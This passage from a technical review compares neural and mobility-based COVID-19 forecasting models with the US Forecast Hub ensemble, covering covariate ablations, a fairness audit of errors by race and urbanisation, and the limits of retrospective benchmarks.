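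The best-known neural entry, GT-DeepCOVID from Georgia Tech, used symptom, demographic, mobility and clinical data to forecast deaths. It appears on only five of the nine dates. The next table compares it and three other models that appear on only some dates with the ensemble and the baseline, using only the dates on which each model appears.

| Model | Dates | MAE for deaths | Ensemble, same dates | Baseline, same dates |
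|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-DeepCOVID | 5 | 296 | 271 | 393 |
| MSRA-DeepST | 4 | 287 | 254 | 408 |
| UT-Mobility | 7 | 433 | 255 | 397 |
| NotreDame-mobility | 4 | 636 | 265 | 407 |

DeepCOVID beat the baseline by 25% but had a higher error than the ensemble on all five of its dates. Its forecast ranges were weaker than its point forecasts, with an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 244, compared with 180 for the ensemble and 284 for the baseline. MSRA-DeepST, a neural network constrained by a compartmental model, did about as well as DeepCOVID relative to the baseline. At four weeks, Facebook's recurrent network only matched the baseline.

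The two models named after mobility did worse than the baseline, which repeats last week's count. UT-Mobility was a regression on distancing patterns from phones. NotreDame-mobility did worse even though it averaged nine compartmental models, each using a different mobility index but otherwise identical. These results show that a model can rely heavily on current mobility without beating the baseline, but they do not prove that mobility data are harmful, because nobody submitted the same models without them.

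### Removing the covariates from Google's model

Google submitted only its full model to the Hub, so its ablation is a retrospective test. The small gains reported earlier, 1.6% for deaths and 2.2% for cases, are percentage points. They are larger in relative terms because the full model's error was only 5.1% for deaths and 5.9% for cases, according to the same supplement.

| Version | Error for deaths | MAE for deaths | MAE for cases |
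|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5.1% | 83 | 8,364 |
| Constant rates, no covariates | 6.7% | 129 | 10,579 |
| No teacher forcing (feeding in observed values during training) | 40.0% | 1,034 | 21,732 |

Without covariates, the MAE for deaths rose by 46 (95% interval 15 to 77), so the covariates clearly improved accuracy on this measure. The gains in percentage error and in cases were not clear, because their intervals include zero. Percentage errors give small states as much weight as large ones, so the difference between MAE and percentage error suggests that the covariates helped most in states with many deaths.

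However, the covariates included past cases and deaths, as in Arık and colleagues' earlier ablation, so some or even most of the gain may come from letting the rates follow recent counts. Google did not remove one type of covariate at a time.

In a January 2021 version of the model, school closures ranked first and the mobility index fourth among the time-varying inputs to the contact rates. A high rank does not mean the input improved the forecast.

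In a separate retrospective test, Google's forecasters replaced the model's predicted covariates for the coming weeks with the values later observed, and the percentage error fell on all but one of the test dates. A forecaster working in real time could gain this benefit only from restrictions that a government had already announced.

### Errors by race and urbanisation

In *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2024) asked whether the Hub's forecasts served all communities equally well. The full audit, in Abrar's dissertation, covers 36 models' weekly case forecasts for 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022. It is also the broadest comparison of live models with and without mobility data.

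Abrar scored each forecast by its pinball loss, which for a quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ and an outcome $y$ is

$$L_\tau = \max\big(\tau\,(y-q),\; (\tau-1)(y-q)\big)$$

The average loss over the seven quantiles is half the weighted interval score (WIS). Abrar divided this average by the county's population and fitted a regression to the square root of the result, controlling for state, age, health, horizon, type of model and phase of the pandemic. Models that used mobility data had scores only 0.4% lower than otherwise similar models without it.

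This difference is highly significant in the regression, but the regression treats 1.5 million forecasts as independent, although many concern the same county in the same week. A difference of 0.4% would hardly matter in practice anyway. Combining models was associated with a far larger gain than adding mobility data. The Hub's ensembles, which combine models with and without mobility data, were about 13% better than a compartmental model without mobility data. Deep learning models were 7% better than the simple baselines but 4% worse than compartmental models.

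Errors were higher in counties with larger Hispanic populations. The loss would evidently be about 8% higher in a county with 30% Hispanic residents than in one with 10%. Abrar reports a 21.6% increase for every extra percentage point, which cannot be right because ten points would then multiply the error by seven. The population share evidently runs from 0 to 1, so the 21.6% compares an entirely Hispanic county with an entirely White one. It also refers to the square root of the loss, so the loss itself differs by about 48% between those two counties.

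The table shows how these gaps differed between models with and without mobility data, again for the square root of the loss.

| Comparison | Without mobility | With mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic with White | +31.2% | +18.5% |
| Black with White | +6.8% | −5.1% |
| Asian with White | −64.9% | −42.9% |
| Small towns and rural areas with large metropolitan areas | +8.8% | +5.8% |
| Small and medium cities with large metropolitan areas | +5.6% | +1.7% |

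Abrar concludes that mobility data generally help to reduce the disparities. This seems to contradict the same dissertation's test of simple models, in which mobility data improved accuracy less in counties with larger Black, Hispanic or rural populations. That test is better evidence about the effect of the data because it compared the same model with and without mobility data. The Hub audit compares different teams' models, and the teams that used mobility data may have handled small counties or those with poor reporting better for other reasons.

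Models with mobility data had nearly the same average error as the rest, so the narrower gap doesn't mean their forecasts were better overall. If these models did relatively better in small towns, they probably did slightly worse in large metropolitan areas.

The estimates by race are less reliable than those by urbanisation. The relative error for Hispanic populations ranged from 102% higher in the first phase of the pandemic to 8% lower in a later one. For Asian populations it ranged from 89% lower to 387% higher. Half of all counties are at most 0.7% Asian, so estimating the error for an entirely Asian county means extrapolating far beyond the data.

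The regression on race also did not control for urbanisation. In Google's trial, the average percentage error was 32% in the most sparsely populated quarter of counties and 12% in the densest. After accounting for density and other traits, Google's forecasters found no significant link between the error and any racial or ethnic group's share of the population. Percentage errors tend to be large where counts are low, so the two analyses measure somewhat different things, but in both, the least urban places were harder to forecast.

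### An LSTM that beat the ensemble in hindsight

Several recurrent networks have beaten the Hub's ensemble in retrospective tests, including Wang and colleagues' LSTM, whose scores used smoothed admissions. Of these networks, the LSTM in *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Du, Dong and colleagues, 2023) has the most covariates. It forecast weekly cases and deaths in the 50 US states, and its inputs covered hospital admissions, vaccination, mobility, a symptom survey, weather and demographics. A second branch forecast the time-varying covariates, and the main branch used those forecasts to predict cases and deaths further ahead.

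Over 52 weeks from August 2020, the average percentage error for cases was 22% one week ahead and 57% four weeks ahead. Du and colleagues report that the network generally outperformed the ensemble, especially at three and four weeks. It did better in more than 60% of the comparisons when cases were growing fast, but did worse than the ensemble when cases were stable or falling slowly.

It was also less accurate in the Midwest, where the autumn wave of 2020 came early. Du and colleagues suspect that a network trained on all states at once learned the trend most of them shared and so kept forecasting growth where cases had begun to fall.

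Du and colleagues made these forecasts retrospectively. They state that they used only data that would have been available at the time, which removes one advantage of hindsight. But they chose among sets of inputs by comparing errors over the same 52 weeks in which they compared the network with the ensemble. The Hub's teams could not test several versions against the outcomes and keep the best.

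The comparison of inputs is still useful because few researchers have run one with a recurrent network over a whole year. The version with only epidemiological data did worst. Adding mobility and then survey data improved the case forecasts, especially at longer horizons. Weather data helped after February 2021 but not over the full year.

One of the mobility inputs was the risk of importing infections, which Du and colleagues calculated from movement data and case counts. The version with mobility therefore probably also included information about outbreaks in other states, which could explain some of its gain, for the reasons discussed earlier.

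In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues added estimated case counts for each variant in 39 states. This improved forecasts made between 20 June and 25 July 2021, as Delta replaced Alpha, but made them worse once Delta accounted for all cases. They assumed that variant data arrived after seven days, but the real average delay was 26 days, so the experiment shows how faster sequencing could help rather than what forecasters could have achieved in 2021. The extra 19 days would have taken up more than half of the five-week period in which the data helped. Omicron took over in about half the time Delta did, so late data would have been even less useful then.

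### Better accuracy without extra data

A forecaster can also improve a neural model by changing its structure. Chen and colleagues' EPI-SST, the transformer with a built-in renewal equation, receives only past counts. For each future step $j$, it updates the reproduction number $R_j$ and uses it to calculate new infections $i_j$:

$$\log R_j = \log R_{j-1} + \Delta_j, \qquad i_j = R_j\, e^{\varepsilon_j} \sum_{k=1}^{6} g_k\, i_{j-k}$$

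The weights $g_k$ are fixed and determine how much each earlier time step contributes to new infections. The neural network supplies the corrections $\Delta_j$ and $\varepsilon_j$, and the model limits their size. It also keeps $R_j$ within set bounds, so one odd input cannot make the forecast grow out of control. The model then adds the delay between infection and reporting.

Besides its lower error for COVID-19 hospital admissions, EPI-SST had a lower RMSE than an LSTM on three other datasets when forecasting two to eight steps ahead: 7% lower for COVID-19 deaths, 13% for measles and 1% for mumps. Its improvement over the best rival on each dataset ranged from about 1% for deaths and mumps to 14% for admissions. For deaths and mumps, that improvement was well within the variation between training runs.

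The renewal equation seems to contribute to the forecasts. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the reproduction numbers in a trained model, the error in its forecast distributions rose by 14%.

These are retrospective benchmarks with no comparison against the Hub's forecasts, so they are weaker evidence than a live result. They also do not rule out a further gain from covariates, which could in principle help the network choose $\Delta_j$. A forecaster could test this by submitting two versions of the model each week for a whole season, one with mobility data and one without.
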